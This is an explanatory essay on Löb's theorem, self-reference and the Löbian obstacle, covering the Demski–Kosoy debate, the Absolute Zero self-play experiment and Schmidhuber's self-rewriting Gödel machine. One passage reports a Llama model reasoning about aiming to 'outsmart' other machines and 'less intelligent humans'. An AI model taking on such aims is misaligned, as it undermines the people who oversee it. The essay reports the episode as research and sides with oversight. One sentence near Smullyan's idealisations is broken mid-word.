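# Whether advanced reasoners would study mathematical logic and self-reference, and what this means for self-modification

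## Formal proof, self-reference and Löb's theorem

Mathematical logic is the mathematical study of proof. One part of it, metamathematics, studies what whole systems of axioms can and cannot prove. Many of these systems can express statements about their own proofs, and in the twentieth century logicians found limits on what such a system can prove about itself. Kurt Gödel announced in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. In 1955 the German mathematician Martin Löb proved the more general result that such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

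The theorems matter outside mathematics because some reasoners, such as a computer program that rewrites its own code, may be able to change how they reason. *Self-modification* means an agent's deliberate change to the program or parameters that decide its later behaviour. A *successor* is the agent that results, or a new agent built to pursue the same goal. A careful agent would want reasons to rely on a successor before creating it. If the successor will reason just as the agent does, judging it reliable amounts to judging the agent's own reasoning reliable, which Gödel and Löb showed is hard to justify.

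This topic raises two questions. The first is whether very capable reasoners would have reason to study logic, self-reference and proof theory (the mathematical study of proofs). The second is whether the theorems restrict how such reasoners can modify themselves, rely on their successors and keep their goals. Answering one settles little about the other. A reasoner might study logic to help check software and never meet an obstacle in its own design, and an agent that had never heard of Löb's theorem would still be unable to find a proof that does not exist. Both questions depend on exactly what the theorems state, so the mathematics comes first.

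### Theories that describe their own proofs

A *formal theory* is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check every proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier sentences by a rule. The notation T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the sentence φ. A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true.

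The sentences of PA are only about numbers, so Gödel gave every symbol, sentence and proof a code number, which lets PA express facts about proofs. The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in *Inference* (2021), points out that the idea is familiar now that computers store programs as long binary numbers. Checking whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code number m is then a calculation, and PA can carry out any such calculation. There is a formula Prf(n, m) that PA proves when n codes a proof of that sentence and refutes when it does not.

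⌜φ⌝ denotes the code number of φ. The sentence "there is a number n such that Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝)" is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the theory proves φ. This is the *provability predicate*, abbreviated □φ. If φ has a proof, a search through 0, 1, 2 and so on will find it, and the theory can verify it. If φ has no proof, the search never ends, and no single calculation shows that it never will.

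Löb's theorem needs only three facts about □, the *derivability conditions*. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first formulated such conditions explicitly in 1939 and Löb later streamlined them. For a theory T at least as strong as PA, and any sentences φ and ψ:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A proof of φ has some particular code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof.
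- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, one can join them and add ψ as a last line. T can prove that this always works.
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is D1 over again, but carried out inside T. The full argument takes about a dozen pages of routine work.

D1 is a fact about T, while D3 is a sentence that T proves. The list does not include □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), though one might expect it to.

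The remaining ingredient is self-reference, which the *diagonal lemma* provides. It states that for every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence S such that T ⊢ S ↔ F(⌜S⌝). That is, T proves that S holds exactly when S's code number has the property F. S refers to itself through substitution, since its own code number would be too long to fit inside it. For the formula with code number n, let diag(n) be the code number of the sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variable with the numeral for n. T can express diag because it is a simple calculation. Let A(x) be the formula F(diag(x)), let a be its code number, and let S be the sentence A(a). Then diag(a) is the code number of S, so S, which is F(diag(a)), is provably equivalent to F(⌜S⌝).

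With this apparatus, a theory can express its own consistency. Let ⊥ be a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ is the arithmetical sentence meaning that T does not prove a contradiction. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* states that if T is a consistent formal theory at least as strong as PA, then T does not prove ¬□⊥. Gödel's argument uses a sentence G that is equivalent in T to ¬□G. T can prove that if T is consistent, then G is unprovable. So if T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G is unprovable and therefore prove G, which no consistent T can do.

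The theorem gives no reason to doubt that arithmetic is consistent, as the logician Raymond Smullyan argues in *Forever Undecided* (1987). An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so trusting a theory because it proves itself consistent would be as foolish as believing a man honest because he claims to be. Smullyan adds that we can prove PA consistent, though not by a proof that can be formalised in PA. *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains that the theorem does rule out Hilbert's hope of justifying strong theories by means of weak ones. Set theory proves everything PA proves but cannot prove its own consistency, so PA cannot prove set theory consistent either.

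### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem came from a question the American logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent in T to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable. Both answers seem consistent, since H could be provable and true, or unprovable and false. Löb showed that H is provable, using an argument that applies to any sentence P for which T ⊢ □P → P.

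*Löb's theorem.* Let T be a formal theory at least as strong as PA. If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

For the proof, suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". T then proves each of the following lines.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ), which is half of line 1.
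3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by D2 again.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the supposition.
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ and show that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The supposition is used only at line 8, to get from "φ is provable" to "φ". L then follows from its own definition, and φ follows from L.

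Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by taking φ to be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, then T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem T ⊢ ⊥, which means T is inconsistent. Löb's theorem also answers Henkin's question. Since T ⊢ H ↔ □H, we have T ⊢ □H → H, and therefore T ⊢ H.

The proof of Löb's theorem resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, so he exists. This reasoning shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what S states. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Priest finds the same structure in both arguments, with "true" in Curry's where Löb's has "provable". On the usual diagnosis, Curry's argument fails because no predicate can obey the rule "φ is true if and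 only if φ" for every sentence φ of its own language, while Löb's argument is sound because provability doesn't obey such a rule. Priest objects that the contrast is less neat than this, because if T is sound, every instance of □φ → φ is true, even though T does not prove them all.

T also proves a formalised version of Löb's theorem for T itself: T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Call this sentence X. By Löb's theorem, T proves X if it proves □X → X. To show that it does, assume □X and □(□φ → φ) inside T. D3 gives □□(□φ → φ), which with □X gives □□φ by D2. This and □(□φ → φ) give □φ, again by D2. Adding the formalised theorem to the ordinary laws for □ yields a small modal logic known as GL, after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures every general law about provability in theories like PA. The same principle underlies the argument that programs able to read one another's code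 can use proofs to cooperate.

### A conjecture, and the missing assurance

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates what Löb's theorem rules out. Call the conjecture C, and consider a mathematician in 1955, when nobody had settled it. She may hope that PA proves C, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule that out. But suppose she tries to prove something in PA that looks easier, □C → C, which means that if PA proves C, then C is true. This seems like a modest claim about PA's reliability, and someone who uses PA every day presumably believes it already.

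Yet the twelve lines above would turn any PA proof of the remark, □C → C, into a proof of C, so the "easier" task is no easier than proving the conjecture. If PA does prove C, it also proves the conditional, but only because any conditional with a provable consequent is provable, and by then the assurance is no longer useful. She cannot get the conditional from PA in advance, as a general licence to accept whatever PA turns out to prove about even numbers.

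The remark is easy to justify from outside PA. If C were false, some even number would be a counterexample, a finite calculation would confirm it, and PA would prove ¬C. If PA also proved C, it would be inconsistent. So anyone who accepts that PA is consistent can conclude that □C → C. This argument can be formalised in PA, which therefore proves ¬□⊥ → (□C → C). To complete the argument, PA would also have to prove ¬□⊥, which it cannot do if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For more complicated conjectures, where a finite calculation need not be able to confirm a counterexample, consistency would not be enough, and the outside observer would have to assume that PA is sound.

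### Adding the soundness schema

The *soundness schema* consists of the sentence □φ → φ for each sentence φ. These sentences are all true if the theory is sound, so the natural remedy is to add them as axioms.

Let T₀ be PA, with provability predicate □₀, and let T₁ be T₀ together with every sentence □₀φ → φ, meaning that if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true. T₁ is stronger than T₀ because its new axiom for φ = ⊥ expresses the consistency of T₀, which T₀ cannot prove. If T₀ is sound, so is T₁, because the new axioms are then true. But T₁ has its own provability predicate, □₁, which satisfies D1 to D3, so Löb's theorem applies to T₁ too. Although T₁ proves □₀φ → φ for every φ, it proves □₁φ → φ only for those φ that it already proves.

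Adding the schema for □₁ in turn gives a theory T₂ with the same gap for □₂, and so on. Combining all the theories in the series does not close the gap either. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes a similar series for set theory, which adds a consistency statement at each stage. A program can still recognise the axioms of the union of all the finite stages, so that union still cannot prove its own consistency, and the process continues from there through the infinite ordinals. It stops at the Church–Kleene ordinal, where the language of set theory can no longer capture the union of the earlier theories.

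The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory T\* whose axioms include its own soundness schema, □\*φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □\* means "provable in T\*". By Löb's theorem, T\* then proves every φ, so it is inconsistent.

Consistency is weaker than soundness, because a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. For example, suppose we add to PA the axiom □₀⊥, "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, but adding it leads to no contradiction. A contradiction would give a proof in PA of PA's consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Someone who relied on this theory would never derive a contradiction from it, but would still be wrong about PA. To act on what a theory proves, one needs at least the theorems that bear on the action to be true.

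People seem to climb the first few steps of the ladder without noticing. Gödel said in a 1951 lecture that someone who perceives a set of axioms to be correct also perceives that they are consistent, and so has a mathematical insight that does not follow from the axioms. A mathematician who trusts PA and reflects on that trust has in effect moved to T₁. A machine that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory cannot take this informal step unless somebody builds it in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, noted in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) that being unable to trust a proof system just like their own may be a problem for self-modifying AIs. This problem is now known as the Löbian obstacle.

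### Smullyan's reasoners

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only D1, D2, D3, the diagonal lemma and ordinary logic, so it holds for any other meaning of □ that meets those conditions. *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (Smullyan, 1986) replaces proof with belief. Bp means that a certain reasoner believes p now or will believe it at some time. The reasoner believes every tautology of propositional logic, and he comes to believe q whenever he believes both p and "if p then q". Smullyan calls such a reasoner *type 4* if he also meets three conditions about his own beliefs, which correspond to D1, D2 and D3.

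| Condition on a theory | Condition on a reasoner |
|---|---|
| D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ | If he believes p, he believes that he believes p |
| D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | He believes: "If I ever believe p, and believe that p implies q, I will believe q" |
| D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ | He believes: "If I ever believe p, I will believe that I believe p" |

To get a self-referring sentence, Smullyan sends his reasoner to an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. If a native asserts p, the reasoner concludes that the native is a knight if and only if p. One of the paper's problems, which William Rapaport's 1988 review reproduces, is a version of Gödel's second theorem. A native tells a type-4 reasoner, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." If the reasoner ever believes himself consistent, he becomes inconsistent. He reasons that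 if he came to believe the native is a knight, he would believe the native's statement, and so believe that he doesn't believe the native is a knight. He would also be aware that he does believe it, which would make him inconsistent. Since he believes he is consistent, he infers that he will never believe the native is a knight. That is what the native said, so he concludes that the native is a knight, and his believing this makes the native's statement false.

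*Forever Undecided* presents Löb's theorem as a story about a health resort. A type-4 reasoner with rheumatism is considering the island's mineral baths. His trusted doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological and will work if he believes it will, but he has no evidence that he ever will believe it. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The reasoner works out that if he came to believe the native was a knight, he would believe the remark, know that its condition had been met, and so believe that the cure would work. According to the doctor, the cure would then work. This is exactly what the native claimed, so the native is a knight. The reasoner now believes this, and concludes without any medical evidence that the cure will work. If φ is "the cure will work", the doctor's advice is □φ → φ and the native's remark is L.

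Read this way, Löb's theorem is about self-confidence. Smullyan calls a reasoner *conceited* if, for every p, he believes that if he believes p then p is true. He calls a reasoner *modest* if he believes this only for those p that he already believes. Löb's theorem states that every type-4 reasoner who has the self-referring sentences available is modest, so if he is also conceited, he believes everything. Smullyan shows in a later chapter that a type-4 reasoner with these sentences can never conclude either that he is consistent or that he is inconsistent, provided he is in fact consistent and *stable*, meaning that he believes that he believes something only if he does believe it.

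A reasoner on the island can escape the argument by no longer believing the rules about knights and knaves. He has no similar escape in arithmetic if he accepts PA and a formula of arithmetic can describe his beliefs, because he then gets the sentence L from the diagonal lemma.

How much of this applies to actual believers depends on the idealisations. The largest is that a reasoner believes every tautology. There are infinitely many, so this takes "something like immortality", but Smullyan is willing to imagine a reasoner programmed to reach each one eventually. Others at the same conference were less willing to accept such idealisations. The assumption that agents believe every consequence of their beliefs was already known as logical omniscience, and Rapaport describes several proposals for avoiding it, including Kurt Konolige's, which gives agents an incomplete set of deduction rules.

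The reasoner also has perfect access to his own beliefs, and knows that he has. His belief is all or nothing, with no room for being ninety per cent sure. And he never takes anything back. Smullyan concedes that a sensible visitor who ran into a contradiction would begin to doubt the rules of the island, and then stipulates that his reasoner goes on believing them. That last idealisation looks to me

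rit the most suspicion where the reasoner is an agent that modifies itself, since such an agent can change what it accepts.

Some of the other assumptions can be dropped. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), considers a person who need not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and applies the theorem to what follows in PA from the sentences the person believes. D1 and D2 then hold automatically. D3 holds if a program could list the person's beliefs, or if the person, whenever they believe something, also believes that they believe it. Schwarz suspects that still weaker assumptions would be enough. He concludes that people of this kind cannot consistently believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent.

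In April 2026 a reader named Alexander found a gap in that last step. Imagine someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0, and who also thinks, in ordinary words, "my mathematical beliefs are consistent". This causes no problem, because the thought is not the arithmetical sentence that Löb's theorem concerns. For a person with finitely many beliefs, that sentence would have to list the code numbers of all of them, and would probably be too long to be one of them. Schwarz accepted the point, though he still suspects there is a real paradox. The gap weakens the argument for human beings, since they hold finitely many beliefs and seldom put them into arithmetic. It weakens the argument much less for an agent designed to act on whatever it can derive from a fixed list of axioms, because such an agent meets the theorem's conditions by construction.

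## The view that capable agents would practise on mathematics and logic

In a 2019 essay, Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns by trial and error would probably study logic, because practice on logical problems would make it better at achieving its goals. This is not obvious, because such an agent may contain no axioms, unlike one designed to act on proofs.

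### Reward, prediction and logic

Demski approaches logic through prediction. Suppose an agent ultimately cares about *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. It could try strategies and keep the ones that get the most reward on average, without ever predicting anything, which is called *model-free reinforcement learning*. Judging hypotheses by their predictions gives the agent much more feedback, though it seems less direct, since forecasting rain is a different task from staying dry. The agent can learn a lot about a place by watching it before acting there, and what it learns turns out to help it act.

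Demski admits that standard theory does not easily explain this advantage. A model-free strategy can build a predictive model inside itself, so explicit prediction may add nothing except a better initial choice of strategies. He considers this a weakness of the theory, because he expects any sufficiently intelligent agent to learn from prediction, whether or not its designers designed it to do so.

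He thinks logic can serve as a third task, useful to the agent in the way prediction is. An agent guessing whether 1,000,003 is prime can check its guess by calculation, without waiting for new observations as a weather forecaster must, and then make up another question. The answer may be no use to the agent, but finding it gives practice in methods of reasoning that the agent can later use in situations it has never met.

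Demski gives the example of an agent that has never played chess but has worked out the rules, perhaps from indirect information. It has no real games to learn from, but it can explore imaginary ones. Demski says that once the agent knows the rules, its progress should be limited by thinking time, not by the number of games it has physically played. If he saw an agent pick up chess quickly, he would suspect that it was learning from hypothetical simulations. Such an agent could get something right on its first real try, which can't ordinarily be expected of a learner, because it has already made many tries in thought. Demski means "right on the first try" as a pointer to how well an agent generalises, not as a formal requirement.

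Demski adds a condition, which he credits to Jack Gallagher, that an agent learning from logic would have to search for the relevant comparisons on its own. To analyse a learner, a theorist imagines a sequence of similar decisions and asks whether the learner eventually does well. The agent itself should not receive that sequence, because whoever chose it has already decided which cases resemble the present one. Demski had earlier proposed a decision rule that scores each strategy by its average performance over a training sequence. That rule does not meet this condition, since it leaves the hard part, choosing the similar cases, to the human trainers.

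### Puzzles that may have no computable answer

In the simplest puzzles, the agent has to find the output of a program that is certain to finish. Demski sees no natural reason to practise only on these. He argues that restricting practice to any one *decidable* class of questions (a class for which some program answers every question correctly) might exclude problems the agent could have learned from.

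A theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 partly supports Demski. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose the agent uses an automatic filter that always returns a verdict and admits only programs that finish. The filter must reject some programs that do finish, because otherwise it would do what Turing proved impossible. Demski suggests admitting any computation, whether or not it finishes. He would also admit questions that are not fully precise, since more realistic scenarios are a better test of everyday judgement.

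### Kosoy's reply: start from a guarantee

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, objected to the argument's starting point. Demski reasons about what happens inside a capable agent. Kosoy replied that we can only speculate about that, but that we should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is by stating what it must achieve. Her usual criterion is a *regret bound*, a guarantee that a learner will not do much worse than an agent that knew the relevant facts from the start.

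Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give an exact definition. An agent acts for T rounds. In each round it chooses an action a, receives an observation o and earns a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A model M assigns to each action a set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. An environment θ is consistent with M if, whatever has happened so far, the distribution of observations after action a always lies in M(a). Let f(a) be the lowest expected reward that any distribution in M(a) allows, and let v be the highest value of f(a) over all actions. An agent that knew M could then guarantee itself an expected reward of v per round. The regret of a learning algorithm π against M is

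Reg(π, M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of ( T·v − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] ),

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards that π earns in θ, and E denotes the expected value. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this quantity for every model in some class. If the limit grows more slowly than T, for instance like √T, the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

For example, if v is 0.7, an agent that knew M could count on 7,000 units of reward over 10,000 rounds. A learner with a regret of 100 can expect at least 6,900, a shortfall of at most 0.01 per round, even though it has to discover M for itself.

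The models are sets because a complete description of the physical world would be far too large for any agent in it to use. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can assign fixed probabilities to how objects will move but can only narrow down what people will do. The robot can still learn the regularities it needs.

The definition refers to reward, not to predictions or proofs. Prediction enters through the algorithms Kosoy uses to prove regret bounds, which draw a model at random according to their current beliefs and act on it. She wanted the use of logic to be justified in the same way, and she wasn't convinced that logic had a meaningful connection to doing well. She said that agents that make up mathematical puzzles were "not necessarily a bad notion", but that somebody had to specify what advantage the puzzles confer.

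She was also unpersuaded by the argument about first tries. If learning theory shows that a property is impossible, no agent has it, including one that uses logic. The chess player must also have some history to learn from, or it could never have learned the rules. She did agree that computing time, rather than data, is sometimes the bottleneck.

### Reasoning before observing

Kosoy's alternative, which she called half-baked at the time, was *Turing reinforcement learning*. A learner can ask a computer to run any program for a limited time. It assumes from the outset that the computer's answers are consistent, and it may know a little about how programs behave, but not enough to prove theorems about them in PA. It can form hypotheses such as "this part of the world behaves like the output of that program", and choose which programs are worth running and when.

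She used an example to show how such an agent could gain from thought alone. Let H₁ be a true hypothesis that describes the environment with a short but slow program, P₁. Because H₁ is simple, the agent needs few observations to learn it, but P₁ takes so long to run that its answers arrive too late to be of much use. Suppose a second program, P₂, always gives the same outputs and is fast but very long. The corresponding hypothesis, H₂, is easy to act on but so complex that learning it directly would take an enormous number of observations. In its free time, however, the agent can run both programs and learn the mathematical hypothesis M, which states that H₁ and H₂ are equivalent. H₁ and M together are then as useful to the agent as H₂.

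For example, when only a few chess pieces are left, a short program can find the best move by searching every continuation, but this is slow. A table listing the best move in every position gives the same answers at once, but it is huge. There is no reason to learn the table by playing real games, because a computer can work it out from the rules.

Kosoy called this "reasoning before observing" and proposed making it a formal requirement. An agent should be able to exploit a mathematical hypothesis combined with a physical one, given enough computational experiments for the complexity of the mathematical hypothesis and enough observations for the complexity of the physical one. This captures much of what Demski wanted from the chess example, without using formal logic.

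Her later work gives the idea a bigger role. Regret bounds fail in worlds with *traps*, meaning irreversible mistakes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of her research programme, describes two possible environments. In one, action A leads to a permanently good state and action B to a permanently bad one, and in the other the outcomes are swapped. No learner can have low regret in both, because it finds out which environment it is in only when it is too late. When there are traps, even working out the best gamble given one's beliefs is intractable in general.

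The second difficulty is mathematical, and practice can help with it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renames the Turing learner a *metacognitive agent* and assumes that running most programs does no lasting harm. Such an agent can experiment freely with computations even where it cannot experiment with the world, and use what it learns to plan better. It can't work out which environment it is in by thinking, but it may work out what to do despite that uncertainty. This would be an advantage of the kind Kosoy had asked Demski to specify, though the theory is far from finished.

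### What Demski and Kosoy still dispute

Demski welcomed Turing reinforcement learning and corrected one reading of his argument. He meant that an agent would become better at judging programs too slow to run by testing ways of reasoning on programs it can run, not that it needs logic to get feedback about the slow ones. Kosoy thought the idea of practising on runnable programs had merit, but said that her framework could accommodate it and that studying it did not require formal logic.

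Demski and Kosoy agree that practice on computations can be useful, but they disagree about what a theory of it should explain. Demski wants to account for things that people seem to do easily, such as estimating how likely an unproved sentence of Peano arithmetic is to be true. His example is *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He says it taught him a good deal about how conjecture works, although it is far too slow to be how humans do it. He suggested that Kosoy had a fixed notion of regret and looked for ways to achieve it, while he was still looking for the right notion. She rejected this, saying that she also keeps refining the criterion.

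Kosoy credits logical induction with moving her towards incomplete models, but does not think the logic was the important part. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she objects that logical induction's guarantee concerns beliefs, not success in reaching goals, and holds only in the limit. The algorithm also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas an efficient agent would choose its own experiments. Demski is separately interested in logic because of agents that can read each other's source code. For that case too, Kosoy would rather study learners that meet repeatedly, and she sketched a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that simulates its opponent instead of proving things about it.

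Her demand for a stated advantage seems fair, and her own proposal partly meets it. But the proposal doesn't show whether, in practice, an agent that invents its own problems gets better at other problems.

### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tested this with language models that had already learned from large amounts of text. They trained the models further without any human-written problems. A single model both proposed and solved the tasks, and they used the programming language Python to check the results.

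Every task involves a program p, an input i and the output o that p produces from i. There are three kinds:

- **Deduction.** Given p and i, predict o.
- **Abduction.** Given p and o, find an input that produces o. Any input that works is correct.
- **Induction.** Given a short description and half of a set of input–output pairs, write a program that also gets the hidden half right.

The process can start from a single program that returns its input. For deduction and abduction, the model sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that differ from them. Python runs the program and rejects it if it produces an error, returns nothing, uses certain risky packages, or gives different outputs on two runs. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If a fraction s of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is 0 when s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise,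 so a task that the solver gets right one time in four gives a reward of 0.75. Badly formatted responses receive a penalty. The proposer therefore does best with problems that are hard for the current model but not impossible.

Zhao and colleagues then measured performance on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks, all human-written. The average score of a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, which used 57,000 of them. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on short programs. Models that other researchers had trained on human-selected programming problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

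These models are small and well behind current ones, so the gains matter more than the final scores. Bigger models in the same family gained more, with 5.7 points at three billion parameters and 13.2 at fourteen billion. Llama 3.1, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from an existing method that used human-selected problems. The Llama model also produced disturbing reasoning about the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that systems of this kind still need oversight.

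Removing parts of the training method one at a time showed which ones mattered. A general seven-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 after training with the full method. With practice on deduction alone, it reached 43.3. It reached 45.4 when it still proposed tasks but was not trained to propose them. Most of the benefit therefore came from solving a variety of self-made problems, and rather little from learning to choose them well.

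The experiment is good evidence for the first half of Demski's argument, that self-invented puzzles can improve reasoning on problems from elsewhere. The system is less like the agent he imagined, because people chose the three kinds of task, the checker and the rewards, and the practice was an explicit training regime. Demski wanted practice to arise from the way the agent thinks. The system also admits only programs that finish and give repeatable answers, a restriction Demski saw no reason to impose. The problems it invented included manipulating strings and computing a triangle's area from its sides. In these respects it is closer to Kosoy's learner with a computer than to an agent that studies logic.

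### From puzzles to metamathematics

An agent could practise on programs forever without becoming interested in what formal theories can prove. Moving from particular calculations to general statements would be one step towards that interest. Kosoy's hypothesis M is already general, since it implies that P₁ and P₂ agree on every input, which no finite number of test runs can establish. Her learner accepts M based on a sample, which is good enough if rare exceptions do little harm. If an opponent chooses the inputs, a proof is much more useful than a sample, so the agent has a reason to learn to prove things. But proving that two programs agree is ordinary mathematics, and most mathematicians don't use metamathematics.

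Demski leaves open the possibility of practising on undecidable questions, which would bring an agent closer to studying logic. Running a program can't show that it never halts, but a proof can. An agent that practised on such questions would need something like a formal theory to check its answers, and would rely on that theory being sound, at least for those answers. It could still do so without examining the theory, as the mathematician working on Goldbach's conjecture presumably relied on PA. It could instead set a time limit and ignore any program that exceeds it. Kosoy's later notes come close to this policy. Her criterion for learning about computations requires nothing about programs that never halt, because no finite amount of experimentation would be enough to learn a true hypothesis about them.

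In those notes, Kosoy also considers whether an agent would ever run out of mathematics to practise on. She suspects that mathematics always has more interesting structure to discover, and says that Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem support this without fully capturing it. An agent can always learn something new trivially, by memorising one more fact, so she proposes a stricter condition: for every true hypothesis about computations there is a sharper true hypothesis that the agent could not reach by adding any finite set of observations to the first. She thinks this very probable but has not proved it. If she is right, a capable agent would always have more mathematics to learn, but the new structure might lie in number theory or geometry and have nothing to do with proofs about proofs.

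Self-reference does appear in Kosoy's work, in the theory of how an agent could use what it has learned to improve its own learning. The agent needs a hypothesis meaning "the belief that this program represents is true", where the belief may itself be about what programs do. Kosoy defines this hypothesis using fixed points, and uses a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani's to show that they exist. A designer of such agents therefore has a reason to study self-reference, as does the agent if it becomes a designer too.

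One reader of Demski's essay suggested that an agent might prove bounds on how well its reasoning methods perform, instead of trying them out on puzzles. The reader thought this made no difference to Demski's claim, since the agent uses logic either way. But proving bounds leads more directly to self-reference, because the agent's own methods become the subject of its proofs. Many such proofs are unproblematic, such as a proof that a sorting routine finishes within a certain number of steps. But if the method is a search for proofs in some theory, and the agent wants to prove in that same theory that whatever the search finds is true, then it is trying to prove the theory's soundness schema, and Löb's theorem applies.

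## The view that self-modifying agents must solve the problem of self-trust

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that searches for proofs about its own code and rewrites itself when it proves that a rewrite would be useful. Ten years later, researchers working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied a simpler agent that acts only on proofs, and found that the agent could not justify building even a close copy of itself. They argued that a theory of self-modifying agents has to explain how such an agent could trust its own reasoning.

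### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's machine runs on an ordinary computer, and its lifetime is a limited number of time steps. Its program, p, has two parts. One part interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs. A utility function, u, gives the total reward the machine can expect from any moment until the end of its lifetime.

The proof searcher starts from axioms stored inside p. They describe:

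- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
- what each operation costs and which inputs count as reward
- what the designer knows about the environment
- arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of memory, including p itself
- the utility function u

Storing a description of p inside p is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

The searcher runs small programs that build proofs line by line. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, delete a line, or record part of the machine's memory as an observed fact. No instruction lets them write down a line without justification. They can also write a candidate replacement program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The machine then checks whether the latest line of the proof has this form, for some time t in the near future:

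u(switch to switchprog at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

If it does, and enough time remains before t, the machine waits until t and transfers control to switchprog, which may rewrite any part of p, including the proof searcher and the axioms. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that uses ≥ instead of > and accepts any change that provably makes things no worse.

Schmidhuber argues that this rule does not favour the first small improvement the machine finds, because "do not switch" means "keep searching", and the right-hand side therefore already includes the value of every better rewrite the searcher would find later. His main theorem is that if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for another one.

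The theorem has to assume that every inequality the axioms prove is true, which is stronger than assuming that the axioms are consistent. A machine with consistent but false axioms could prove that a harmful switch was useful, and make it.

Schmidhuber can assume this because he is reasoning about the machine from outside. The machine has a harder task because, to compare switching with not switching, it must work out the value of later rewrites that it will make on the basis of proofs it has not yet found. Schmidhuber reports that people often asked him what stops later changes from being destructive. He replied that the machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful for all the changes that follow. In this reply he specifies what the proof must establish, but not how the machine could find one.

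Such a proof is sometimes easy to find. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where the best policy is to press a lever forever. A short proof shows that the machine should switch to pressing the lever, and the machine may even delete its proof searcher. Since the new program will never act on a proof, the machine does not have to trust any future proofs.

In another example, Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort of making the change. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. The natural argument for the change assumes that whatever the searcher proves useful is useful, which is an instance of the soundness schema for the machine's own axioms. The machine can add axioms, but the ones Schmidhuber describes are theorems it can already derive, and by Löb's theorem it cannot derive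 the schema.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, and adds that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This underrates outside observers. A designer who believes the axioms are true can approve a rewrite because the machine acts only on proofs.

### The step that the parent cannot take

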